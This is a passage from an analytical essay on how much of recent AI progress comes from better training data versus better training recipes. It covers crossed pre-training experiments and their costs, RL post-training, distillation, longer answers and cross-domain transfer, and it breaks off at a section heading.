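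The researchers trained a Llama model with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the Transformer) with 420 million. They used two tokenizers and three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. Including public models, they had over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They couldn't afford to train every combination, so they compared models that differed in only one factor.

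Changing the corpus shifted the curve a lot, while switching from Llama to Mamba or changing the model size, optimizer settings or context length had little effect. Two models trained on the same corpus to the same loss will therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks, even if their architectures are very different. A better recipe still helps because it reaches a given loss with less compute, but the corpus determines how well a model with that loss does on the benchmarks.

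This supports using loss to compare recipes on a single corpus, as Gundlach and colleagues and the NanoGPT speedrun do. It doesn't show that a recipe saves the same amount of compute on every corpus, which would have to be true for Patel and Han's multipliers to be independent.

The conclusion about architecture also depends on the tests, which mostly cover knowledge and common sense. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained Transformers and recurrent models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the recurrent models matched or beat the ordinary Transformers on similar benchmarks almost every time. He then tested whether the models could recall a birth year stated earlier in the input. With 500 unrelated tokens in between, the recurrent models' accuracy fell to between 72% and 98%, while the Transformers stayed at 99.5% or above.

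Ai2 found a similar problem within the Transformer family. It trained 26 controlled 7-billion-parameter models to study four architectural choices that appear in the Olmo, Llama or Qwen models. Each choice alone had a minor effect on how well a model handled long inputs, but combining three or more could lower its scores by up to 47%. Short multiple-choice questions would probably not reveal this interaction between parts of the recipe.

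### What Patel and Han's choices leave out

The recipe gain depends heavily on which recipe represents 2025. OLMo-2's developers wanted stable training at 7 to 32 billion parameters and probably cared little about efficiency at 290 million. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun do optimize for small models, and Gundlach estimates their progress at 1.6× a year with the data held fixed. Over six years, that compounds to about 17×, more than the 12× that Patel and Han find for data.

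The comparison is inexact because the speedrun measures loss and contributors can tune their recipes to one model size and one corpus. But UltraFineWeb's classifier had a similar advantage, since its developers trained it on evidence of what improves a model. The experiment may therefore compare data selected for its measured benefit with a recipe designed for much larger models.

OLMo-2 is also a dense model, so the experiment leaves out mixture-of-experts designs. The online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many recent changes to leading open models, including designs with 384 experts and new ways to balance the work among them. The commenter estimates a gain of about 2× from the Muon optimizer alone. That is more than Wen and colleagues found for Muon's family of optimizers, but a comparison that ends with OLMo-2 would leave out even a much smaller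 gain.

Patel and Han also did not investigate whether synthetic text can extend a corpus without hurting the model. Their corpora contain no expert-written solutions or practice environments. Including these would probably increase data's share, at least on tests that cover the same subjects.

With only one corpus and one recipe per year, a single odd choice can distort the trend. In Patel and Han's results, neither the Pile nor the GPT-NeoX recipe fits the pattern. The Pile's result could come from a mismatch with the tests, since the Pile contains a lot of specialized writing and the OLMES questions are fairly simple. That mismatch would also be a problem for Millidge's version of the experiment, which starts from the Pile.

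OLMES may also be a noisy way to compare corpora. Ai2 staff checked this on models with a billion parameters in *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*. They found that nine OLMES tests plus MMLU were much less sensitive to a change of data than DataComp-LM's main set of benchmarks.

Finally, the experiment covers only part of software progress. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that software progress is about 10× a year. The experiment's 1.57× a year is only about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. The rest may come from sources such as larger scale, distillation, private methods or post-training, where the balance of data and algorithms could be very different.

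### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run.

Their argument draws on Millidge's essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which criticizes the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for small reductions in loss. The optimizer is one example. In Gundlach and colleagues' tiny Transformer, AdamW had a compute multiplier of 1.67× over plain SGD. But in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge writes that many optimizers, including SGD with momentum, are not good enough for scaling, and that scaling only became possible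 with Adam and its relatives. If a large run fails with the old optimizer, no finite compute multiplier describes the gain from the new one.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a model's attention mechanism needs, is a less extreme case. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a major concern. The technique became much more important as models grew.

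Patel and Han also suspect that better data matters less for larger models, because bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Large runs also need more text than a strict filter leaves. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. At that upper limit, 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, which is most of DataComp-LM's unfiltered pool.

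Both arguments imply that recipes should account for more of the gain at larger scale. The missing expert and synthetic data implies a smaller share for recipes, so it isn't clear whether 72% is too high or too low for current models.

### Differences that small runs hide

Allen-Zhu's study gives direct evidence that a small experiment can miss a real improvement to a recipe. It tests Canon layers, which add less than 0.2% to a model's parameters and let each token's internal representation draw directly on those of the three tokens before it.

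In an earlier study, Allen-Zhu tested them on models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. After careful tuning, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between seeds, and most other architectural differences disappeared too. Each run used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment.

The new study uses one to two trillion tokens and models with up to 8 billion parameters. This time, the Transformer with Canon layers did better in all eight matched pairs. At 8 billion parameters, it reached the ordinary Transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, a compute multiplier of about 1.4×. There is no sign that the saving shrinks with scale. It was 32% at 3 billion parameters, and at 1.3 billion it was 25% with one trillion tokens and 37% with two trillion.

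However, Allen-Zhu changed the corpus as well as the number of tokens. The earlier models trained on FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama, and the new ones on Nemotron-CC, which combines filtered pages with pages rewritten by a language model. He says he can't tell whether more tokens or better data made the difference. If better data did, the value of this architecture depends on the corpus, which is the kind of interaction a crossed design measures.

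Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, both with and without Canon layers, would do much to answer the question. One run of each would cost roughly $34,000 in total, at the study's reported speed and an H200 price of about $2.50 an hour.

The study also allows a rough comparison of data, tuning and architecture at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia reports that a model trained on Nemotron-CC scores 3 points higher than one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, averaged over ten benchmarks. Allen-Zhu's ordinary Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's on the same data and budget, and adding Canon layers raised the average on a slightly broader set of benchmarks by 0.8 points.

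So the choice of corpus still matters a great deal at 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget, though all three corpora are recent. Two ordinary Transformers also differed by 2.5 points, so a researcher who tuned the new recipe well and the old one poorly could easily mistake better tuning for architectural progress.

### A better test

A stronger version of the experiment would train all four combinations of old and new recipes and data, with three seeds each, at 10¹⁹, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It needs several compute budgets because, as Forethought points out, a single measurement is enough only if researchers already know that a gain doesn't depend on scale. This applies to gains from data too, since they may shrink as models grow.

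The repeated seeds are mainly for measuring the interaction. In terms of scores, the interaction is

I = S(new recipe, new data) − S(new recipe, old data) − S(old recipe, new data) + S(old recipe, old data)

where S is the average score of a combination. If individual runs vary with standard deviation σ and each average covers n seeds, the standard error of I is 2σ/√n. That is twice the standard error of the average effect of data or of the recipe. With one seed and a σ of one point, the standard error is two points, and with three seeds it is still about 1.2. Researchers would also have to average over several checkpoints, since Allen-Zhu found that MMLU scores can move by 2 to 3 points from one to the next.

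Converting scores into compute multipliers requires a curve of score against compute for each combination of recipe and data, so runs between the three main budgets would help. Adding them would take little extra compute, because the largest runs use nearly all of the total.

The choice of corpora is harder. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens and one of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1.8 trillion. The smaller run would go through OpenWebText about 20 times and the larger one about 200 times, so the results would mostly show the harm from repetition. To measure the effect of quality alone, researchers would have to collect more text with the old methods, for example by following many more links from Reddit. To measure the effect of everything that changed about data, including the amount, they would use the old corpus at its original size. These are different measurements,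 as the disagreement about GPT-2 showed.

Using Nemotron-CC as the new corpus would bring in rewritten text, which Patel and Han left out. Adding another corpus with synthetic math and code would come closer to what Millidge described. Researchers could first screen candidate corpora with small runs. *DataDecide* (2025) tests how reliable such screening is, using models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters. It measures how often the small models correctly predict which corpus is better for the largest ones.

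No ordinary benchmark works well across a 100,000× range of compute, because large models score near the maximum on easy tests and small models score around chance on hard ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the loss on correct answers. This loss fell smoothly even for a model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

A reader of Patel and Han's essay thought they should have used perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Testing on text that resembles neither corpus would make that comparison fairer, and OpenAI already tracks its own models in a similar way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the figure on its main held-out dataset falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The dataset comes from OpenAI's own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting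 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), so a corpus with more code would still have an advantage. A fair test would need several private collections of text on different subjects.

Cotra and Denain also show why a good measure of progress is not enough without controlled runs. Across 13 OpenAI base models, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Compute, recipes and data could all have changed between those models, so we can't tell from the loss alone which was responsible.

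### What the test would cost

Allen-Zhu's runs provide a realistic price. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. It took about 40,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and cost roughly $100,000. This implies $2.50 per chip-hour and about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each chip. The cost of a run in dollars is then

cost = 2.50 × C / (3.3 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

where C is training compute in FLOP. The model sizes in the table assume 20 tokens per parameter.

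| Compute per run | Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.29 billion | 5.8 billion | 8 | $21 | $250 |
| 10²² FLOP | 9 billion | 180 billion | 8,300 | $21,000 | $250,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 830,000 | $2.1 million | $25 million |

The total is about $25 million. Adding all 12 runs at each of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP would bring it to about $28 million. These figures exclude staff, evaluation, failed runs and the tuning of each combination. They also assume that old recipes use the chips as efficiently as new ones. Small runs often use them less efficiently, but they cost only $21 each, so this barely changes the total.

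Tuning at every scale could easily double the cost. Allen-Zhu trained each model at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating seeds, which also shows whether a result holds in a second run. The same compromise would work here. Researchers could also run a single seed per combination at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cut the cost at that scale to about $8 million, but they would have to estimate the noise there from the smaller runs.

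The experiment at 10²² FLOP is the best value. For about $250,000 plus tuning, it would extend to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget and show whether data's advantage is shrinking and whether the overlap between recipe and data is real. If the data gain fell from 12× to 4× while the recipe gain rose, the case for extending their result to larger models would be very weak. If both stayed about the same, the more expensive runs would mainly check for recipes that fail at scale. When an old recipe fails, researchers should report that as a finding, since fixing the recipe until it works would erase part of the progress they want to measure.

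Even 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what leading companies can use. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Twelve runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $2.5 billion at the same price.

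## Attributing the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training

Even a $2.5 billion version of the crossed experiment would cover only pre-training, and much of the progress since late 2024 came from post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Patel and Han's models had no post-training, so their figures for data and recipes exclude its gains.

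RL also initially used little compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. A tenfold increase in that RL compute would add only about a third to the total. A statistical fit based on total training compute would therefore count nearly all the benefit of the increase as software progress.

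### How training on graded tasks works

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build RL tasks. Their example of a task starts with a code repository that has a bug. The environment supplies the files and tools, the prompt is an instruction to fix the bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests.

The model attempts each task several times, and the grader scores every attempt. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the trainer then compares each score with the others for the same task:

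Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If longer reasoning leads to more correct answers, the updates make it more likely.

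If a model succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task can therefore be useless for training one model but excellent for training a slightly better one. With a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Barber and Denain's interviewees often wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%.

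The tasks and their graders count as data here, and so do any worked examples the model imitates before RL begins. Khatri and colleagues first trained their model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning examples. The update rule, the number of attempts and the permitted length of an answer count as part of the recipe. The two categories overlap, because an update rule that ignores tasks on which every attempt gets the same score is also selecting data.

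### The size of the combined gain

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated a compute multiplier for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic models on science and math tests centered on roughly 10× and ranged from about 1× to 100×.

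The gain was uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores barely changed on a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photo was taken. The multiplier may also be too low, because the GPT models used for the curve improved in other ways as they grew, which makes extra compute look more useful than it was.

Ho and Berg call o1's gain over GPT-4o an algorithmic improvement, but the two models differed in training method, training tasks and answer length, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

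### Changing the algorithm

Khatri and colleagues kept the tasks and the starting model fixed. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems, held out 1,000 for testing, and described each algorithm by the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

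Some changes raised the ceiling itself. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, and the update depends on the ratio of the two. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling on the success rate from 0.52 to 0.61. A compute multiplier can't describe a gain like this, because the old version would never reach a success rate of 0.55, however much compute it got.

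The researchers then combined the best choices into one recipe and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, most versions reached a similar ceiling, and the precision fix made little difference. Going back to an older loss function mainly slowed the model's improvement, reducing B from 2.01 to 1.77. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between the gains from different parts of a Transformer.

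These ceilings come from extrapolation. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well as a curve with a ceiling. A short run may therefore not reveal whether a new algorithm raises the ceiling or only reaches the same one sooner.

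The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the model's size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models, using the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO raised accuracy from 31.2% to 58.0%, while SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached only 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 85.8%, the best result of the methods tested, but Li did not run GRPO at that size.

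Part of this reversal concerns formatting. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under strict rules for presenting the answer and 62.9% under looser ones. The roughly 240 runs also took only about 235 GPU-hours in total, so they provide little evidence about long RL runs like those of Khatri and colleagues.

### Changing the tasks

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had run out of useful problems. Its developers had already given it over 20,000 GPU-hours of RL. Further training on 400 new environments, each a program that generates problems and makes them harder as the model improves, raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the compute.

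Their other comparison better isolates the effect of the tasks. With another 1.5-billion-parameter model and an identical training setup, training on the new environments beat training on DeepMath-103K, an existing set of math problems, by about 2 points. Some of that advantage probably comes from the new environments' broader coverage, since the benchmarks included code and logic as well as math.

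More varied training can help a model even when the number of attempts stays the same. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), researchers trained a model to plan deliveries in a simulated city, using 2,400 attempts each time. Expanding the pool from 200 tasks to 144,000 raised the model's simulated income by 47%. In a separate test, going from one city map to eight raised it by 61%. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems took up to five times fewer samples than training on easy problems alone, although the mixture also differed in other ways, such as the kinds of operations involved.

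*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that adding types of environment sometimes lowered performance when total compute was fixed. The study used a pool of 200 environments that require a model to interpret images. Training one model on a mixture gave scores 10.7% lower than training a separate model for each environment. When the researchers converted the images to text, the gap shrank to 1.3%. Choosing 30 environments that covered different skills worked better than using the whole pool.

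The choice of baseline can hide the training method's contribution. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests of using software tools rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978. This training can't happen without environments, so the 20-point gain comes from both the environments and the training method. The later steps, such as from 500 environments to 1,978, better isolate the effect of adding environments, and they showed diminishing returns.

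### A small crossed experiment

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) varied both method and tasks, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The tasks were multi-step arithmetic puzzles, such as filtering a range of numbers and then finding the median. One set had 100 easy problems, and another had 100 of mixed difficulty.

For the simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem from the starting model and trained it to imitate the correct ones. GRPO used the same total of 19,200 answers, but sampled them from the model as it improved, and the model also learned from incorrect answers. Chaudhry trained each combination three times.

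| Method | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Gain from mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 65.9% | 69.6% | 3.7 points |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gain from GRPO | 8.4 points | 9.2 points | |

The two effects are close to additive, with an estimated interaction of less than one point. But based on the variation between repeated runs, that estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true interaction could easily be moderate. Averaging over both orders, as with Patel and Han's figures, attributes about two-thirds of the 12.9-point improvement to the method.

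That is the opposite of the pre-training result, but the changes in data were much smaller. Both problem sets came from one generator and used the same grader, whereas Patel and Han's corpora span six years of work. The comparison also favors GRPO because rejection sampling kept far more answers to easy problems than to hard ones. GRPO's advantage was mostly on the hard problems.

Chaudhry also tested how much of GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring problems on which all sampled answers get the same score. Limiting rejection sampling to 73 problems that the starting model solved sometimes, but not always, did not improve its results. Running three rounds, each sampling from the latest improved model, recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on those problems. The rest of the lead could come from learning from failures, fresher samples, a higher learning rate or GRPO's larger number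 of samples on this set.

### When neither cause works alone

Two of Chaudhry's control runs show how much the method depends on the grader. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from the starting model's 67.3% to 78.7%. With the same algorithm and problems, accuracy fell to 63.7% when any answer in the right format was rewarded, and to 47.7% when scores were random. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

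The starting model mattered as well, because GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce if the model had never found a correct answer. Before GRPO, the model already solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. GRPO made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but it didn't increase the share of problems solved within 64 attempts.

Suppose that graded problems alone add nothing, the RL method alone adds nothing, and together they give a tenfold gain. Adding the problems first credits the whole gain to the method, and adding the method first credits it all to the problems. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns 50% to each. This is an extreme case, because graded problems had uses before this kind of RL, for example in rejection sampling.

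That figure would be the same whatever the tasks or the method were like. It also depends on how finely we divide the ingredients, even when the training itself is unchanged. If the problems and the graders count separately and both are essential, each of the three ingredients gets a third, and data's share rises to two-thirds. Counting the starting model as a fourth ingredient brings data's share back to half.

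Researchers can still use a crossed design to answer narrower questions. With the starting model and compute fixed, they could measure how much 2026 tasks add under a 2024 algorithm, and how much a 2026 algorithm adds on 2024 tasks. The results would help a developer decide what to improve next, but they would not show what share of o1's improvement came from data.

The results would also apply only to that starting model. If the 2026 tasks were too hard for it, the old algorithm might never produce a success, and the measured value of the new tasks would be zero. The same tasks could be valuable with a stronger starting model. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several models and report how often each one succeeded at the tasks before training.

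### The missing teacher

Distillation can make new data look much more efficient than it is. DistilBERT's multiplier of about 33 is based only on the compute used to train the student, which was 3% of the teacher's. If the teacher's compute is divided among ten such students, each student's total is 13% of the teacher's compute, and the multiplier falls to 7.7. With 100 students, it is 25.

The right number depends on the question. A company that already has the teacher can train another student with the smaller amount of compute. An estimate of how much compute the world needed to reach that ability for the first time has to include the compute used to train the teacher.

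The same problem affects experiments on RL tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026) tested whether adding environments improves a model that operates a computer. Repeating RL for every set of environments was too expensive, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the tasks and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on its successful attempts. Adding environments while keeping the amount of data fixed improved the Qwen model modestly. But the compute used to train Qwen doesn't include the compute Anthropic used to develop Claude, and some of what Qwen learned came from Claude's skill rather than from the environments.

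Distillation can distort even a before-and-after comparison that seems clean. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, but Ho and Berg note that V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1. Comparing V3 with R1 would therefore miss some of the gain from reasoning training. Preparing a dataset can also take a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K took 127,000 GPU-hours to build, more than the RL run for R1-Zero, although the chips may not be comparable.

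### Longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which training figures leave out. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer with or without extended thinking. They attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to extended thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

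The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and estimated what it would have scored at the older model's answer length. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training, with answer length held fixed.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
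|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Both analyses assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the newer model's starting point, and Ord's uses only this one pair of models. The split is best read as showing when a company pays for the improvement, not what caused it. As Ord says, RL taught the model to make productive use of answers up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained little from the same allowance, so the 28 points on MATH need both the training and the extra tokens. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) concludes that most gains from RL come from this use of longer answers and that RL itself scales poorly.

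The extra compute per answer can be large. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model pre-trained with ten times the compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. A smaller reasoning model that matches it by writing 30 times as many tokens would then use more than nine times as much compute per answer. A 10× training multiplier leaves out this extra compute, but comparing models at the same compute per answer would account for it.

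Performance also levels off once answers exceed a certain number of tokens, according to an analysis in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the idea that most recent progress depends on rising costs of this kind. A model that completes a ten-hour project will write more than one that completes a ten-minute task, and hiring a human for the project would also cost more. The essay proposes measuring the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a new model does longer tasks at the same fraction, the improvement doesn't bring AI closer to being uneconomical.

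The author suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but used invented data to illustrate the argument. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of completing tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

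## Whether gains from targeted training carry over to other tasks

Most of these RL experiments tested a model on problems much like the ones it had trained on. The choice between Millidge's account and the pipeline account depends largely on whether the training also improves the model's other abilities. If it does, each data purchase covers several skills, and a company spends less in total than if it had to buy data for every skill separately.

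### Training aimed at the benchmark

Rising benchmark scores alone don't show transfer, because developers can choose training data with the benchmarks in mind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much this matters. The paper treats training on the actual test questions as cheating, but considers it legitimate to add other multiple-choice questions to a corpus or to pick the corpus that gives the best benchmark scores.

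They tested 56 pre-trained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare older and newer models at equal compute, they fitted

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is pre-training compute, and c marks the compute at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, the grade-school math test.

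The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested the models again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked math problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, a drop of 93% on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K. Neither remaining lead was statistically significant.

This extra training takes little compute. The math problems contain about 200 million tokens, and three passes over them would add only 0.03% to the compute of a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens. The training is also enough to recreate the original gap. When the researchers gave one pass of it to the older models alone, those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than they had before.

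On MMLU, the newer models had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Scoring models in two ways showed this. In one, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the other, it never sees the list, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Test | Newer models' lead without a list of options | Lead in multiple-choice form | Lead after equal training |
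|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

For the same compute, the newer models didn't know noticeably more than the older ones. GSM8K is different because it is meant to test the ability to solve word problems, and a model that learned to solve them from 600,000 worked examples has that ability. The result shows that older models could acquire it from data with little extra compute, not that newer models lack it.

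This is some of the best evidence for Millidge's claim that better-targeted data drove benchmark progress, at least for the models of 2022 to 2024. It is weaker evidence that training recipes did not improve. Newer models tend to be smaller and to train on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which should make them somewhat less accurate for a given amount of compute. Yet Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of compute. Improvements in the recipe or the general corpus may have made up for the less efficient split between model size and training text.

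Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 chat models and on five harder benchmarks. With the correction, the best scores at each level of compute have improved about a sixth as much since November 2023 as they had without it. Benchmark-based estimates of software progress, such as Scher's catch-up rates, would probably fall too with the same correction. But the study doesn't include reasoning models, and it doesn't show whether training for one subject helps with another.

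### Training on one field and testing on others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 public models trained with RL to their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks covering math, code, and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields covered by a model's RL training and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Eight models got worse even in the fields their RL training covered, and three lost more than 20 points in other fields. Differences in answer format or length may account for some of these changes.

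Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and settings, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on math, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. Math training also improved coding, but both math and code training lowered scores on the tests of law, medicine and finance. None of the three copies had a statistically significant average gain outside its own field. Oddly, the copy trained on other subjects improved at math and got worse on tests of the subjects it was trained on.

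In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found more transfer, but only into certain fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Math, code and science scores often improved after training on a different field. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved much only after training on the same kind of task.

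The gap can be large. On logic grid puzzles, two public 32-billion-parameter models trained mainly on math scored about 1%, while the version trained on all six fields from the same starting point scored 45%.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 improves so easily at math, code and science because it had already seen a lot of all three in pre-training. RL on almost anything might then bring out what the model had already learned. If so, some apparent transfer comes from data the developer had already collected, and we shouldn't expect the same benefit in fields with little public text.

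Other experiments disagree even about closely related fields:

- **Math to code:** Hu and colleagues found a gain. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that math training helped with puzzles but often hurt coding, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports almost no effect on code or science.
- **Other fields to math and science:** These were among the fields that gained most in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from each of four fields, they suffered more interference from other training than puzzles and logic did.
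- **Games to algebra:** *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model did poorly on the games themselves.

The starting model seems to explain some of the disagreement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

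The same study suggests that RL affects other tasks by making a model use some problem-solving strategies more and others less. Across 16 sampled answers to each of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after math training. Performance on another task improves if it needs one of the favored strategies. For example, the Qwen model's success rate on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, rose from 3.8% to 9.9% without any training on planning. Performance falls if a task needs a strategy that has become rare.

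*Gym-V* (2026) trained models on six kinds of visual task and tested each model on the kinds it had not been trained on. It gives a similar explanation for its worst results, which is that training had taught the model a default strategy that worked on one kind of task but was wrong for another.

Even the choice of problems within one field can have this effect. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard math problems instead of a mixture, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, a math competition, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple coding. A developer who measured only math would have concluded that the data had improved.

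### Office work and tool use

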